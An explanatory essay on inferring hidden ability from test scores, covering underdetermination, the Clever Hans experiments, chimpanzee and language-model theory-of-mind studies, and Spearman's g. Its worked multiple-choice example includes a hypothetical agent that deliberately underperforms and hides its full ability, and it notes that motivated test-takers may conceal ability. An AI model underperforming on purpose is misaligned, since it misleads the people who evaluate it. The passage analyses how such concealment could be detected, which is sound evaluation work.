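# What test scores show about hidden ability: rival explanations and underdetermination

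## How one test score can have several explanations

A test score records what a person, animal or machine did on one occasion, but people who read it usually want to know what the test-taker can do. This ability, usually called a capability in AI systems, cannot be observed directly, so they have to infer it from behaviour. The inference is often safe, but quite different test-takers can get the same score. A pupil who gets nineteen out of twenty sums right may understand addition or may have copied from a neighbour. A rival explanation accounts for the score without the ability in question, or with a different ability instead.

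Philosophers of science call this general problem underdetermination, meaning that the evidence doesn't settle what we should believe. Kyle Stanford illustrates it with a grocery bill in *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If we know only that someone spent ten dollars on apples at one dollar each and oranges at two dollars each, we can rule out six oranges. But they could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples.

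### The horse that did sums

The classic case in testing is a horse named Hans, who answered arithmetic questions for visitors to a Berlin courtyard in 1904. *Clever Hans* (1911), by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes how the horse's owner, a former mathematics teacher called von Osten, had spent four years teaching him with wooden pins, a counting frame and carrots. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot. Asked to add two fifths and one half, he tapped nine and then ten. He also gave dates, spelled words using a numbered table of letters, and indicated which note spoiled a chord. The case was hard to dismiss because he also answered strangers when von Osten was away. Thousands of people watched, including professional trainers, and none could find a regular signal.

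On 12 September 1904 thirteen men signed a report on the horse. They included the circus manager Paul Busch, the director of the Berlin zoo and Carl Stumpf, who headed the city's Psychological Institute. They had divided up the task of watching von Osten, with one man watching his head, another his left hand and Busch the whole person, and nobody had seen any signals. They therefore ruled out deliberate tricks under the conditions of their investigation. They also ruled out unintentional signs, but only those "of the kind which are at present familiar", and recommended a proper scientific inquiry. They took no position on whether Hans could think, but many people read the report as confirmation that he could.

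Stumpf began the inquiry in October, and his co-worker Pfungst ran the experiments, most of them in a canvas tent in the same courtyard. Pfungst reasoned that if Hans worked out the answers himself, it should make no difference whether the questioner knew them. So he held up cards with numerals, sometimes looking at the card first and sometimes not. For sums, he had von Osten whisper one number into the horse's ear and whispered another himself, so that only Hans, if anyone, could know the total. He alternated the two conditions so that fatigue or strange surroundings could not explain a bad run. Later he fitted Hans with large blinders and compared trials in which the horse managed to see the questioner with trials in which he did not.

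| Condition | Trials | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals, questioner knew the number | 42 | 98% |
| Numerals, nobody present knew it | 49 | 8% |
| Sums, questioners knew the total | 31 | 29 (94%) |
| Sums, nobody knew the total | 31 | 3 (10%) |
| Large blinders, Hans saw the questioner | 56 | 89% |
| Large blinders, Hans did not see the questioner | 35 | 6% |
| Large blinders, observers could not tell | 11 | 18% |

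Hans wore the blinders in all of the last three conditions, so discomfort cannot account for the collapse from 89% to 6%. With an earlier, smaller pair, Hans strained to see over the edge, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could be sure whether he had succeeded. He answered correctly in 72% of those doubtful trials. Von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse had seen nothing, and by that count Hans answered more than half of the questions correctly without seeing anyone.

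The signal was a head movement. After asking a question, a person bent forward a little to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner jerked their head up slightly, without intending or noticing it, and Hans stopped. Pfungst and his colleagues timed both events with stop-watches and put the horse's reaction time at about 0.3 seconds. The timings were clear for two of the questioners and less clear for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest. Pfungst confirmed the explanation by making the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for three plus four, kept still until the count reached 14, and got 14. Twenty-six trials of this sort went the same way.

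### A rival that nobody had on the list

The commission did consider involuntary signals. In his introduction to Pfungst's book, Stumpf insists that he never ruled them out in general. If there were any, he expected a nasal whisper, a faint sound made with closed lips that a Danish psychologist had used to explain apparent telepathy. He had ruled out movements because he could not believe that a horse would notice what a circus manager missed. The commission therefore left open the possibility of signals of some unknown kind, but in September nobody could say what they were.

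Kyle Stanford uses the term "unconceived alternative" for an explanation that fits the available evidence about as well as the favoured one but that nobody has thought of yet. He developed the idea for broad scientific theories, such as those of mechanics. While scientists accepted Aristotle's mechanics, he argues, the available evidence also supported Descartes's, which nobody had imagined. The same later happened with Newton's mechanics, and then with its successors. If scientists have repeatedly failed to think of well-supported rivals, they are probably failing to think of some now. John Stuart Mill had already worried in the nineteenth century that besides the hypotheses people entertain there are "probably a thousand more" that human minds are not equipped to conceive.

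Many philosophers find this too pessimistic. Philip Kitcher replies that doubters should produce a rival explanation so that everyone can see whether it is serious. Kyle Stanford concedes that the historical record is fallible evidence, well short of proof. Kitcher's policy would have served a newspaper reader badly in September 1904 but well in December, which perhaps shows that it works once someone has looked for rivals.

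Pfungst's trials also suggest a way around part of the difficulty. When nobody present knew the answer, nobody could signal it to Hans, even through a sense that physiologists had yet to discover. Pfungst could therefore show that the horse did no arithmetic without first thinking of the head movement, by removing every source of the answer except calculation. This rules out a whole class of explanations at once, including those nobody has thought of, but only if no other source remains. It is easy to miss one. In 14 trials Pfungst gave Hans dates and asked for the day of the week, and Hans got 4 right. The groom was standing by during that series and happened to know the days in question. Pfungst writes that with more remote dates, both the groom and Hans were lost.

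### What stands between an ability and a score

Von Osten did not accept the verdict. He had long maintained that Hans noticed when a questioner was ignorant, lost respect for him and answered with any nonsense that came to mind. He was separating what we now call competence and performance, terms that the linguist Noam Chomsky made standard in the 1960s. Competence is the underlying ability, and performance is the resulting behaviour, which also depends on memory limits, effort, the answer format and luck.

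The distinction between ability and performance is reasonable, and anyone who has marked a tired child's work relies on it. But it means that "Hans can add" does not by itself predict how many times Hans will tap. To predict that he will tap nine times, we also need further premises, called auxiliary assumptions, such as that he has understood the question and that he wants the carrot. If he taps fourteen times, we may conclude that he cannot add, or we may still hold that he can and give up one of the assumptions.

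The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in physics early in the twentieth century. He argued that physicists never test a hypothesis in isolation, only a whole group of hypotheses together. When the prediction fails, at least one hypothesis in the group is false, but the experiment "does not designate which one should be changed". Philosophers now call this holist underdetermination.

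Duhem's example was Léon Foucault's experiment on light. The particle theory predicted that light would travel faster in water than in air, and the wave theory predicted that it would travel more slowly. Foucault's result favoured the wave theory. Duhem replied that the result refuted the particle theorists' system as a whole, including their assumptions about how water acts on the particles, and that physicists could surely have kept the particles and changed something else if they had cared to. Kyle Stanford remarks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* that Foucault saw a greenish spot of light to the right of a whitish one. Drawing a conclusion about the speed of light from those spots required many auxiliary assumptions.

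When a prediction fails, it can be right to blame an assumption rather than the theory. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they postulated another planet, Vulcan, but it doesn't exist. Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit. The failed predictions alone could not show that explaining Uranus's path required a new planet and explaining Mercury's required a new theory.

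People who believed that the horse Hans could calculate also found ways to explain his failures. In September the commission ran five trials in which one man gave Hans a number and left, and von Osten, who did not know the number, then came in and asked for a calculation with it. Hans mostly just tapped out the number. His defenders could point to the commission's record that in two of the trials the first man had mistakenly told him to repeat it. Von Osten later blamed the horse's moods for failures when the questioner did not know the answer. He needed another explanation for the failures with blinders, because the questioners in those trials did know the answers. In his December report, Stumpf foresaw that others could still claim the experiments had ruined the horse's mind, and he answered that Hans was still solving problems for von Osten as brilliantly as before.

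Larry Laudan, a philosopher who thought his colleagues made too much of Duhem's problem, pointed out that being able to save a hypothesis does not entitle anyone to do so. W. V. O. Quine, who extended Duhem's problem from physics to all knowledge, would answer that the standards of entitlement are themselves beliefs open to revision. Quine's answer is hard to refute in general, but it does not help much in von Osten's case. Von Osten could explain any failure after the fact by assuming that the horse was sulking. That assumption gave nobody a reason to expect that Hans, asked for 13 by a man who knew what 13 is, would go on to 20 because the man had not straightened up.

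### Ties that evidence breaks and ties that it cannot

Contrastive underdetermination occurs when a body of evidence supports two or more incompatible hypotheses equally well. Unlike holist underdetermination, which arises when a prediction fails and somebody has to decide what to blame, it can arise when every prediction succeeds. Throughout the summer of 1904, people who believed that Hans calculated and people who believed that he read the questioner both expected right answers. Each successful exhibition therefore confirmed both hypotheses, and even a thousand more would not have helped decide between them.

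That tie was transient, meaning that new evidence could end it, and it lasted a few months. Tulodziecki's *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* describes a longer one, the seventeenth-century dispute over whether light consists of particles or waves, which stayed open for most of a century until an experiment with a white spot of light broke the tie. Underdetermination is permanent when no possible evidence would decide the matter. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gives an example from Newton's physics, in which the whole universe is either at rest or drifting in one direction at constant speed. Newton's laws predict the same observations either way, so nobody inside the universe could tell which is true. Two theories that agree in this way about everything observable are empirically equivalent. Philosophers disagree about whether many real theories have empirically equivalent rivals.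 Laudan and Jarrett Leplin object that theories that tie today may become distinguishable once instruments or auxiliary assumptions change, and John Norton has argued that one proposed pair, Newton's gravity as a field and Newton's gravity as curved spacetime, is a single theory in two notations.

"Hans calculates" and "Hans reads the questioner" were never empirically equivalent, because they predict different results when the questioner doesn't know the answer. No one had tested this carefully enough until that autumn. Two explanations may fit the evidence equally well because nobody has run the right test, or because no possible test could distinguish them. These cases are easy to confuse, but the practical difference is large, since a better experiment can help only in the first.

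One can also invent a rival explanation of Hans's answers that no test of them could rule out. Suppose that he could add perfectly well, but preferred to follow the questioner's head whenever anyone tested him, and tapped at random when there was no head to follow. Kyle Stanford considers similar invented rivals, such as the claim that a theory is false but the world behaves as if it were true whenever somebody observes it. He thinks they amount to the old philosophical worry about an evil demon who deceives us about everything. Because they can be raised against anything we believe, they are no special problem for any particular claim. This seems right about Hans, but less clearly right about test-takers with a known motive to do badly, because that motive is itself evidence that they may be hiding an ability.

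### How a score moves the odds

So far "supports equally well" has been a loose phrase. Probability theory gives it an exact sense. Take two incompatible hypotheses and ask of each how probable it made the result that actually occurred. The result favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. This is the law of likelihood, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* sets out, it follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. For hypotheses A and B,

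odds of A against B after the result = odds before the result × P(result if A) / P(result if B).

If both hypotheses made the result equally probable, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay exactly where they were.

Pfungst's arithmetic tests illustrate the rule. Hans got 29 out of 31 sums right when the questioners knew the answers and 3 out of 31 when they didn't. If he was doing the arithmetic himself, his success rate should have stayed about the same, and the probability of exactly 3 right would be less than one in 10²⁹. If he depended on a signal and without it hit the right number about one time in ten, the probability is about 24%. That ratio outweighs any reasonable prior confidence that Hans could do arithmetic. At the exhibitions, the ratio was close to 1 because both explanations predicted his correct answers about equally well.

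Only the ratio of the probabilities matters. Even a correct hypothesis may give a particular score a probability of a few per cent, and this does not count against it if its rivals make the score no more probable. The hypothesis "Hans has some understanding of number" is too vague to fix the probability of any particular result. Likelihoodists, statisticians who want to report only likelihood ratios, refuse to apply the law to such hypotheses. The classical school of statistics that descends from R. A. Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson rejects the law altogether. The law is least controversial when every hypothesis comes with exact numbers, as in the comparisons below.

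### Eighty right out of a hundred

An agent (it could be a student or a program) answers 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each and gets 80 right. Somebody who has no idea of the answer still hits it one time in four, so one may want to correct for guessing. If the agent knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

Setting this equal to 0.80 gives *k* = 0.55/0.75, or 73.3%. Here *k* is a latent variable, a quantity that nobody has observed and that is estimated from the scores using a statistical model. The estimate is good if the model is true. The model assumes that the agent knows some answers, guesses the others, and does nothing else. This assumption is hypothesis A. Under it, the agent gets 73.3 questions right from knowledge and a quarter of the remaining 26.7 by luck, which adds 6.7 for a total of 80.

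Now suppose the agent has seen many of these questions before. On hypothesis B, it can solve only 20 out of every 100. It remembers the answers to two thirds of the other 80, which is 53.3, and guesses at the remaining 26.7, getting a quarter of them (6.7) right. Its total score is 80.

Hypothesis C is that the agent can solve every question but doesn't much care, so it tries on only 73.3% of them and answers the rest at random. It earns 73.3 points from the questions it tries and about 6.7 from lucky guesses, and again scores 80.

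The fractions of a question cause no problem if the percentages describe a large pool from which the examiner drew the hundred questions. Under each hypothesis, every question has an 80% chance of a right answer, and a score of exactly 80 has a probability of about 10%, so all the likelihood ratios are 1. Someone who began with odds of 6 to 3 to 1 for A, B and C still has those odds after seeing the score. The correction for guessing gives 73.3% in each case, although the agent can actually solve 73.3% of the questions under A, 20% under B and 100% under C.

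The hypotheses predict different scores when the examiner changes the test. If the examiner uses new questions of the same kind and difficulty, which the agent cannot have seen, the score stays at 80 under A and C. Under B, the agent has no remembered answers to use, so it solves 20 questions, guesses on the other 80 and gets 20 of those right, for a score of 40. A reward for right answers, large enough to make the agent try, raises the score to 100 under C. It doesn't change the score under A or B, because there the agent was already doing its best.

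| Hypothesis | Original test | Fresh questions | Original test with reward | Fresh questions with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: knows 73.3%, guesses the rest | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B: solves 20%, remembers two thirds of the others | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| C: solves all, tries on 73.3% | 80 | 80 | 100 | 100 |

A few fresh questions can be enough to distinguish A from B. Each right answer is twice as probable on A as on B (0.8 against 0.4), and each wrong answer is three times as probable on B as on A (0.6 against 0.2). If the agent gets eight out of ten right, the likelihood ratio is therefore 2⁸/3², or about 28 to 1 in favour of A. The odds on A, B and C, which were 6:3:1, become roughly 6:0.1:1. The odds between A and C have not changed, and no number of fresh questions would change them. Offering the reward on fresh questions separates all of the hypotheses in a single sitting.

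Asking the same hundred questions a second time takes less work and sometimes helps. Under A and B, the agent would get about 75 questions right both times, since only the lucky guesses change. Under C, it would get about 64 right both times if it chooses afresh which questions to bother with. If it skips the same ones again, it would get about 75, and the retest wouldn't distinguish C from A and B.

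Suppose the examiner offers the reward and the score stays at 80. Duhem would point out that this result alone doesn't refute C, because C predicts a score of 100 only with the auxiliary assumption that the reward worked. An agent that can solve everything but has no interest in the reward would still score 80. The examiner can test the assumption separately by checking whether the same reward makes the agent work harder at a task where effort is easy to measure. If no incentive ever has an effect, C is reduced to the hypothesis that the agent has an ability it never uses, and it begins to resemble the claim about the horse that could add but always preferred not to.

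Explanations other than A, B and C can also fit the same scores. Suppose an agent knows none of the answers and always picks the longest option. Suppose too that the question writers qualified their true statements more carefully than their false ones, so that the right option is the longest in 80 of every 100 questions. This agent scores 80 on the original test and on fresh questions by the same writers, and the reward doesn't change its score, so it matches A in every column of the table. Trimming the options to equal length would lower its score to 25 and leave A's unchanged. But the examiner would first have to suspect that the right options tend to be longer, and the writers are as unaware of this habit as von Osten was of his head movements.

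## Chimpanzees and what others can see: mind-reading or rules about behaviour

In 1978 the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a "theory of mind", the ability to attribute mental states such as wanting, seeing and believing to oneself and others. Researchers still disagree. Pfungst could settle the case of Clever Hans because a horse that calculates and a horse that reads its questioner behave differently when nobody present knows the answer. But in most situations, a chimpanzee that understands what others see behaves just like one that has only learned what others do when they face something. Much of the research since 1978 has looked for situations in which the two would behave differently.

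### Begging and stealing

Captive chimpanzees beg from people by gesturing, which works only if the person can see the gesture. *What Young Chimpanzees Know about Seeing* (Povinelli and Eddy, 1996) reports fifteen studies with young chimpanzees and preschool children. In the best-known ones, a chimpanzee could beg from either of two familiar people, only one of whom could see it. For example, one person might have a bucket over her head while the other held a bucket on her shoulder. The chimpanzees showed no preference for the person who could see them, even though they had handled buckets, blindfolds and cardboard screens themselves. They did better when one person had turned her back, a contrast that Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001) discuss in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* A rule such as "beg from whoever is facing you" would produce this pattern without any idea of seeing.

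Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello suspected that the experimental set-up had caused the negative results. Nearly all of these results came from experiments in which a chimpanzee had to communicate cooperatively with a human, whereas many of the suggestive observations from the wild involved chimpanzees competing with each other (Kaminski, Call and Tomasello 2008). So they made chimpanzees compete for food. In the experiments reported in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (Hare, Call and colleagues 2000), they put a high-ranking and a low-ranking chimpanzee in rooms on opposite sides of a test room, with two pieces of food between them. The low-ranking animal could see both pieces, but a small barrier hid one of them from the high-ranking animal.

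The low-ranking animals preferred the piece that only they could see. They might have been watching which piece the rival moved towards and taking the other, so in some trials the experimenters gave the low-ranking animals a small head start and released the rival only after they had chosen, and the preference remained. In the 2001 experiments, low-ranking animals were more willing to approach food when the rival had not watched the experimenter hide it.

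Hare's group concluded that chimpanzees know what others can see, and they treated the begging failures as failures of performance. Someone who doubts that chimpanzees have this ability can instead look for another explanation of the successes.

### The logical problem

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, accept that chimpanzees form abstract ideas about behaviour. For example, a chimpanzee that sees another with bristling hair and pursed lips recognises a threat display and expects a charge. But they argue that experiments like Hare's cannot show whether chimpanzees also think about mental states.

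Suppose a chimpanzee does infer that its rival has seen the food. It has to infer this from something it can observe, such as the rival having faced the food with nothing in between. So it must already have a category for that observable situation. But experience could also have taught it what rivals in that situation do next, which is go for the food. The two routes are:

facing the food → has seen it → will go for it

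facing the food → will go for it

Both explanations predict that the chimpanzee will leave the food alone. Whenever an experimenter explains an animal's success by its knowledge of what others see, a matching rule can explain the same success by connecting the observable cue directly to the behaviour. Philosophers call this the logical problem. According to a review of Robert Lurz's book *Mindreading Animals* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Gilbert Harman, Daniel Dennett and Jonathan Bennett each raised a difficulty of this kind in their comments on Premack and Woodruff's original article.

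Better controls may not settle whether chimpanzees read minds or follow rules about behaviour. In one of the 2001 experiments, one dominant animal watched the food being hidden and a different one then came to compete for it. Povinelli and Vonk call the first Joe and the second Mary. If the low-ranking animal goes for the food when Mary appears, it may be thinking that Mary never saw where the food went. It may also be relying on the rule that animals go for food if they were present and facing it when it was hidden, and Mary wasn't present. Povinelli and Vonk expect that "control will chase control with no end in sight". The philosopher Lurz gives a similar reading of the original experiment, described in a review in American Scientist. On his reading, the low-ranking animal need only predict that its rival won't try to get food to which it lacks a direct line of gaze, which is a geometric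 relation.

The strong impression that a scheming chimpanzee is thinking about other minds is not reliable evidence that it is. Povinelli and Vonk suggest that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees could already predict behaviour in sophisticated ways, and that human ancestors later gained a second system that describes the same behaviour in terms of minds. If so, chimpanzees would do many of the things we do, and we would automatically see minds behind their actions, whether or not they can think about minds themselves.

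Each of Hare's results was about as probable if the chimpanzees were reading minds as if they were following a good rule about lines of gaze, so by the likelihood rule the experiments could not change the odds between these two hypotheses. They did rule out the possibility that the low-ranking animals were just reacting to the rival's movements.

### Goggles that only the wearer understands

In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a way to distinguish mind-reading from rules about behaviour, which became known as the goggles test. An ape first tries on two pairs of mirrored goggles, one transparent and one opaque, that look the same from outside except for the colour of the rims. Then the ape meets two people, each wearing one of the pairs, and can beg from either. An ape that understands seeing should remember what wearing each pair was like and beg from the person in the transparent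 pair.

If the ape has never watched anyone else wear the goggles, a rule about behaviour cannot guide it here. It has had no chance to learn that people in red-rimmed goggles ignore gestures, and because the colour is arbitrary, evolution cannot have supplied a rule either. Only the ape's own experience of wearing the goggles connects the colour with sight.

Povinelli and Vonk endorsed the idea and described a version with a red and a blue bucket. They required that the cue be arbitrary and that the animal had never seen others behave in association with it. If a chimpanzee then begged from the person wearing the bucket that the animal itself could see through, they wrote, we could be "highly confident" that it represented that person as seeing. This was unusually useful coming from sceptics, because it committed them in advance to a result that would count against their view.

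The early attempts failed. Vonk and Povinelli put opaque or see-through visors on buckets and found no preference. Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015), in *The goggles experiment*, tried a method that had worked with 18-month-old infants. They let 25 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda look through a mask made of fly screen or try to look through an opaque one. An experimenter then held up a mask that looked the same and turned her head towards a toy under a camera. A chimpanzee that had experienced the mask as opaque should have followed her gaze less often. The chimpanzees looked at the correct camera in about 60% of trials and the wrong one in about 33%, whichever mask they had experienced.

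Karg and her colleagues did not conclude from this that chimpanzees lack the ability. They suggest that following a gaze is fast and nearly automatic, so it may not draw on what the animal understands. This illustrates Duhem's point, since they kept the hypothesis and blamed the assumption that gaze-following would reveal the ability. But they also designed a second experiment, involving stealing, that did not depend on that assumption.

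The experimenter sat facing the chimpanzee with a box of food on either side of her. The chimpanzee could reach into either box from its side, but if the experimenter saw its hand, she pulled the food away. One box had an opaque lid that hid the hand. The other had either a transparent lid or one made of four layers of black fly screen. Before each trial, the experimenter moved peanuts behind the open lids so that the chimpanzee could learn which one it could see through. Once closed, the screen lid looked opaque from the chimpanzee's side, though the experimenter could still see through it. She kept her body centred and looked down between the boxes so that her posture gave the chimpanzee no clue.

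Of the 19 chimpanzees, 18 learned during training that she took back any food she could see them reach for. In the test they preferred the opaque box to the screen one and to the transparent one, but not in a control condition in which she left the room. The effect was small. They chose the opaque box about 56% of the time, or 13 or 14 trials out of 24, where chance would give 12. In the last two sessions of training, when they could see which box she was facing, they had been right at least 83% of the time. They also did no better with the transparent lid than with the screen, although the lid should have been easier.

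A further weakness is that the experimenter pulled the food back from the screen box whenever a chimpanzee reached into it, so after the first such trial the animal had seen somebody behave in association with the lid. Strictly, Povinelli and Vonk's second condition holds only until then. Karg and her colleagues looked for learning between the two sessions and between the first and last trials, and found none. But with 18 animals and a preference of six percentage points, a modest amount of learning would be hard to detect.

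Hare and colleagues (2006) limit their summary of successes to natural competition over food, without arbitrary cues such as masks. Povinelli and Vonk hold that these natural contests are the least informative, because evolution is most likely to have shaped special rules for them. The goggles test needs an arbitrary cue to rule out this explanation, but chimpanzees find tasks of this kind hard, so failing it is only weak evidence that they don't understand what others can see.

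### Looking at the wrong box

In another version, the apes only had to watch a video. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, tested 29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans. Each ape first saw objects pass behind one of two cloth barriers, which looked the same from a distance. One was opaque, and the other was see-through from close up. In the video, an ape-like character called Kong hid an object in one of two boxes while an actor watched. The actor then went behind the barrier, and Kong moved the object to the other box before taking it away. When the actor came back, he reached towards the midpoint between the boxes for six seconds.

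An ape that knew the barrier was opaque, and understood what that implied, should expect the actor to search the first box, because he falsely believed the object was there. An ape that knew the barrier was see-through had no reason to expect him to search either box. All the apes watched the same video, so nothing the actor did could explain a difference between the groups.

The researchers measured where the apes looked first and how long they looked at each box. First looks did not differ between the groups. For looking time, each ape's score was the time spent on the first box minus the time spent on the other, divided by the total, so two seconds on the first box and one on the other would give 0.33. On this measure, the opaque group favoured the first box and the see-through group favoured neither. The difference between the groups had a *p*-value of 0.033, which means that if the barrier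 made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about once in thirty experiments.

This evidence is not overwhelming. Of the 47 apes, 17 looked at neither box, which left 13 in one group and 17 in the other. Only one of the two measures showed an effect, although earlier studies had found it to be the more consistent one. There are also doubts about the method, because attempts to repeat the original looking experiments on human children and adults have mostly succeeded with one version of the story and failed with another. Kano and his colleagues chose the version that had proved harder to repeat. Their result agrees with an earlier study of apes by Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016). Some groups of people may simply look where the object last was, but that habit would have drawn the apes to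 the other box.

Heyes had raised a different worry about a similar study of infants. Infants who had worn a see-through blindfold might have found the blindfold on screen less distracting, and so have been more likely to notice that the object was gone. Kano and his colleagues checked for this in apes and found that the two groups paid equal attention to the barrier and to the object's movements.

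Even a secure result would not settle exactly what the apes understand. In 2008 Call and Tomasello still found no evidence that chimpanzees understand false beliefs, and concluded only that they understand what others perceive and want. Philosophers and psychologists have since proposed possibilities in between. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill propose that a simple system could record where somebody last encountered an object, without representing beliefs as such. It would pass tests in which an object is moved but fail tests in which somebody mistakes one object for another. Kano and his colleagues agree that apes have not yet been given the second kind of test.

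### When a rule changes to fit

The old rule, that "agents tend to search for things where they last saw them", cannot explain Kano's result, because the actor did the same things in front of both groups. A defender can instead propose that an ape learns from its own experience which materials block a line of sight, and expects others to search wherever they last had an unblocked line to the object. This revised rule fits the results with the lids and the barrier, and requires no assumptions about mental states.

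This is essentially Lurz's objection to the goggles test. An ape that tries on the goggles may learn the physical fact that one pair lets a line of gaze through and the other does not, and apply it to the next wearer. The psychologist Gergely Csibra similarly argues that seeing is a mental concept only if it refers to a relation between a mind and an object, and that an animal can use the physical relation without having the concept. Karg and her colleagues reply that the chimpanzee would still have to work out how a lid that looks opaque from its own side looks from the other side, which they consider a fairly advanced form of perspective-taking.

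Laudan and Leplin argued in 1991 that when two theories make the same predictions, the tie is provisional, because instruments and auxiliary assumptions change. The chimpanzee case partly supports this. The simple rule about lines of gaze and the mind-reading hypothesis made the same predictions for everything in Hare's test room, but their predictions differed once a few layers of fly screen were added.

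But then the revised rule replaced the old one. Critics of Laudan and Leplin had already made this reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. As long as a theory always has some equivalent rival, it is difficult to know whether to believe the theory, even if the rival is different each time.

In 1996 André Kukla described a way to construct a rival to any theory T: suppose that everything T implies about observable things is true but T itself is false. For chimpanzees, the rival is that they behave in every possible test as mind-readers would but do not read minds. No experiment could distinguish this from the claim that they do read minds. Kyle Stanford classes such rivals with the evil demon, as a doubt that can be raised against any belief. Some philosophers dismiss the logical problem on the same ground, since any theory about something unobservable has a counterpart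 that mentions only observable things.

A behavioural-rule explanation seems testable if it names a specific rule. The claim that some behavioural rule matches whatever the chimpanzee does is just Kukla's recipe applied to chimpanzees, but the claim that chimpanzees track lines of sight and learn from experience what blocks them is specific enough to fail. It can be tested where someone sees a thing without a straight line of gaze to it, as in a mirror. Lurz and his colleagues used mirrors in this way in 2018, and Kano and his colleagues cite the results as evidence against the line-of-sight explanation. Lurz has also designed tests in which things look different from how they are, where a rule about physical facts alone should predict the wrong behaviour.

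Even when a revised rule fits the results, it does not inherit the probability of the rule it replaces. Suppose that before the goggles tests somebody gave mind-reading a probability of 40%, the simple rule 50%, and the rule with learned barriers 10%. A clear success that is practically impossible under the simple rule would raise mind-reading to 80% and the rule with learned barriers to only 20%, although both explain the success equally well. If the success were only four times as probable under either of these hypotheses as under the simple rule, which is perhaps closer to what a 56% preference justifies, mind-reading would rise to 64%. These results depend on the starting figures, and somebody who had expected from the outset that chimpanzees learn about barriers would hardly need to change their view.

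Both sides have appealed to parsimony, the preference for the simpler explanation. Defenders of mind-reading argue that humans and chimpanzees separated only about six million years ago, so the same behaviour probably has the same cause. Povinelli and Vonk reply that close relatives can differ, since some bats echolocate and their closest living relatives don't. They add that a mind-reading chimpanzee would need ideas about behaviour as well as ideas about minds, which makes mind-reading the more complex hypothesis.

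In *Ockham's Razors*, the philosopher Elliott Sober treats the chimpanzee as a black box, with visible stimuli going in and behaviour coming out, and asks what mechanism connects them (described by Andrews, 2016, in *Snipping or Editing?*). He thinks simplicity counts as evidence only when there is a reason to link it to truth or accurate prediction, as there sometimes is. Suppose six cues each affect five responses. Linking them directly takes thirty connections, while linking them through a single intermediate state takes eleven, six in and five out. The second model has fewer adjustable quantities, so it is less likely to fit accidents in the old data and should predict new data better if it fits the old data about equally well. This is a good argument against explaining the chimpanzee's behaviour by thirty separate habits, but it doesn't show whether the intermediate state means "sees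 the food" or "has a clear line to the food", because both versions have eleven connections.

Povinelli later lost much of his confidence that any current experiment could reveal such higher-order thinking in animals. The revised line-of-sight rule is a serious rival, though a weaker one than the simple rule was in 2003, and the published results modestly favour mind-reading about sight.

### Stories for language models

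The same dispute has arisen over language models. In a standard false-belief test for children, a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, somebody moves it, and the child has to say where the character will look. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Michal Kosinski (2024) gave models forty tasks of this general kind. Each included matched stories in which the character's belief was true, and a model had to answer every version correctly to get credit. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Tomer Ullman (2023) had shown that an older model, GPT-3.5, could pass for the wrong reason. In one familiar story, a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn, and a character who reads the label expects chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still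 answered that she believed it held chocolate. It had apparently learned how such stories usually go, a rival explanation that a small change of wording could expose.

Passing altered stories does not settle the question either. Matthew Riemer and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks Are Broken for Large Language Models*, distinguish predicting what a partner will do from acting well on the prediction. The open models they tested could often do the first but struggled with the second, even when the partner followed a very simple strategy. The best models of 2026 are much stronger, so the gap may have narrowed. Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind Evaluation in Large Language Models*, trace much of the disagreement to the unsettled question of whether a model should only match people's answers or also reach them the way people do. Heyes's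 way around the logical problem is hard to apply to language models because it depended on an animal that had looked through the goggles itself and had never read or heard what people can see through them. A language model has learned about sight almost entirely from what people have written.

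## The general factor of human intelligence: one cause or many small ones

Psychologists testing people faced the choice between one hidden state and many separate links long before Sober raised it for the chimpanzee. Someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others. A person with a large vocabulary will probably also be better than average at completing patterns, doing sums and repeating strings of digits, although these tasks seem to have little in common. Psychologists call this the positive manifold, and van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, treat it as by far the most important fact a theory of intelligence has to explain.

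*g versus c*, a comparison of individual and group intelligence, reports that archived results from many IQ tests often contain items whose correlations with the rest are low, zero or negative. (A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together.) The paper suggests that test-makers may need to remove such items. Removing them makes sense if a general ability exists and these items measure it badly, but it also means that editing may partly explain why the items in finished tests tend to correlate positively.

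### One factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence or *g*, enters into every mental test. Each test also calls on something of its own, a specific factor. With all scores on a common scale (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the theory is

score on test *i* = λᵢ × *g* + specific part of test *i*.

The number λᵢ is the test's loading, which equals the test's correlation with *g*. The specific parts are uncorrelated with *g* and with each other, so two tests correlate only through *g*, and their correlation is the product of their loadings.

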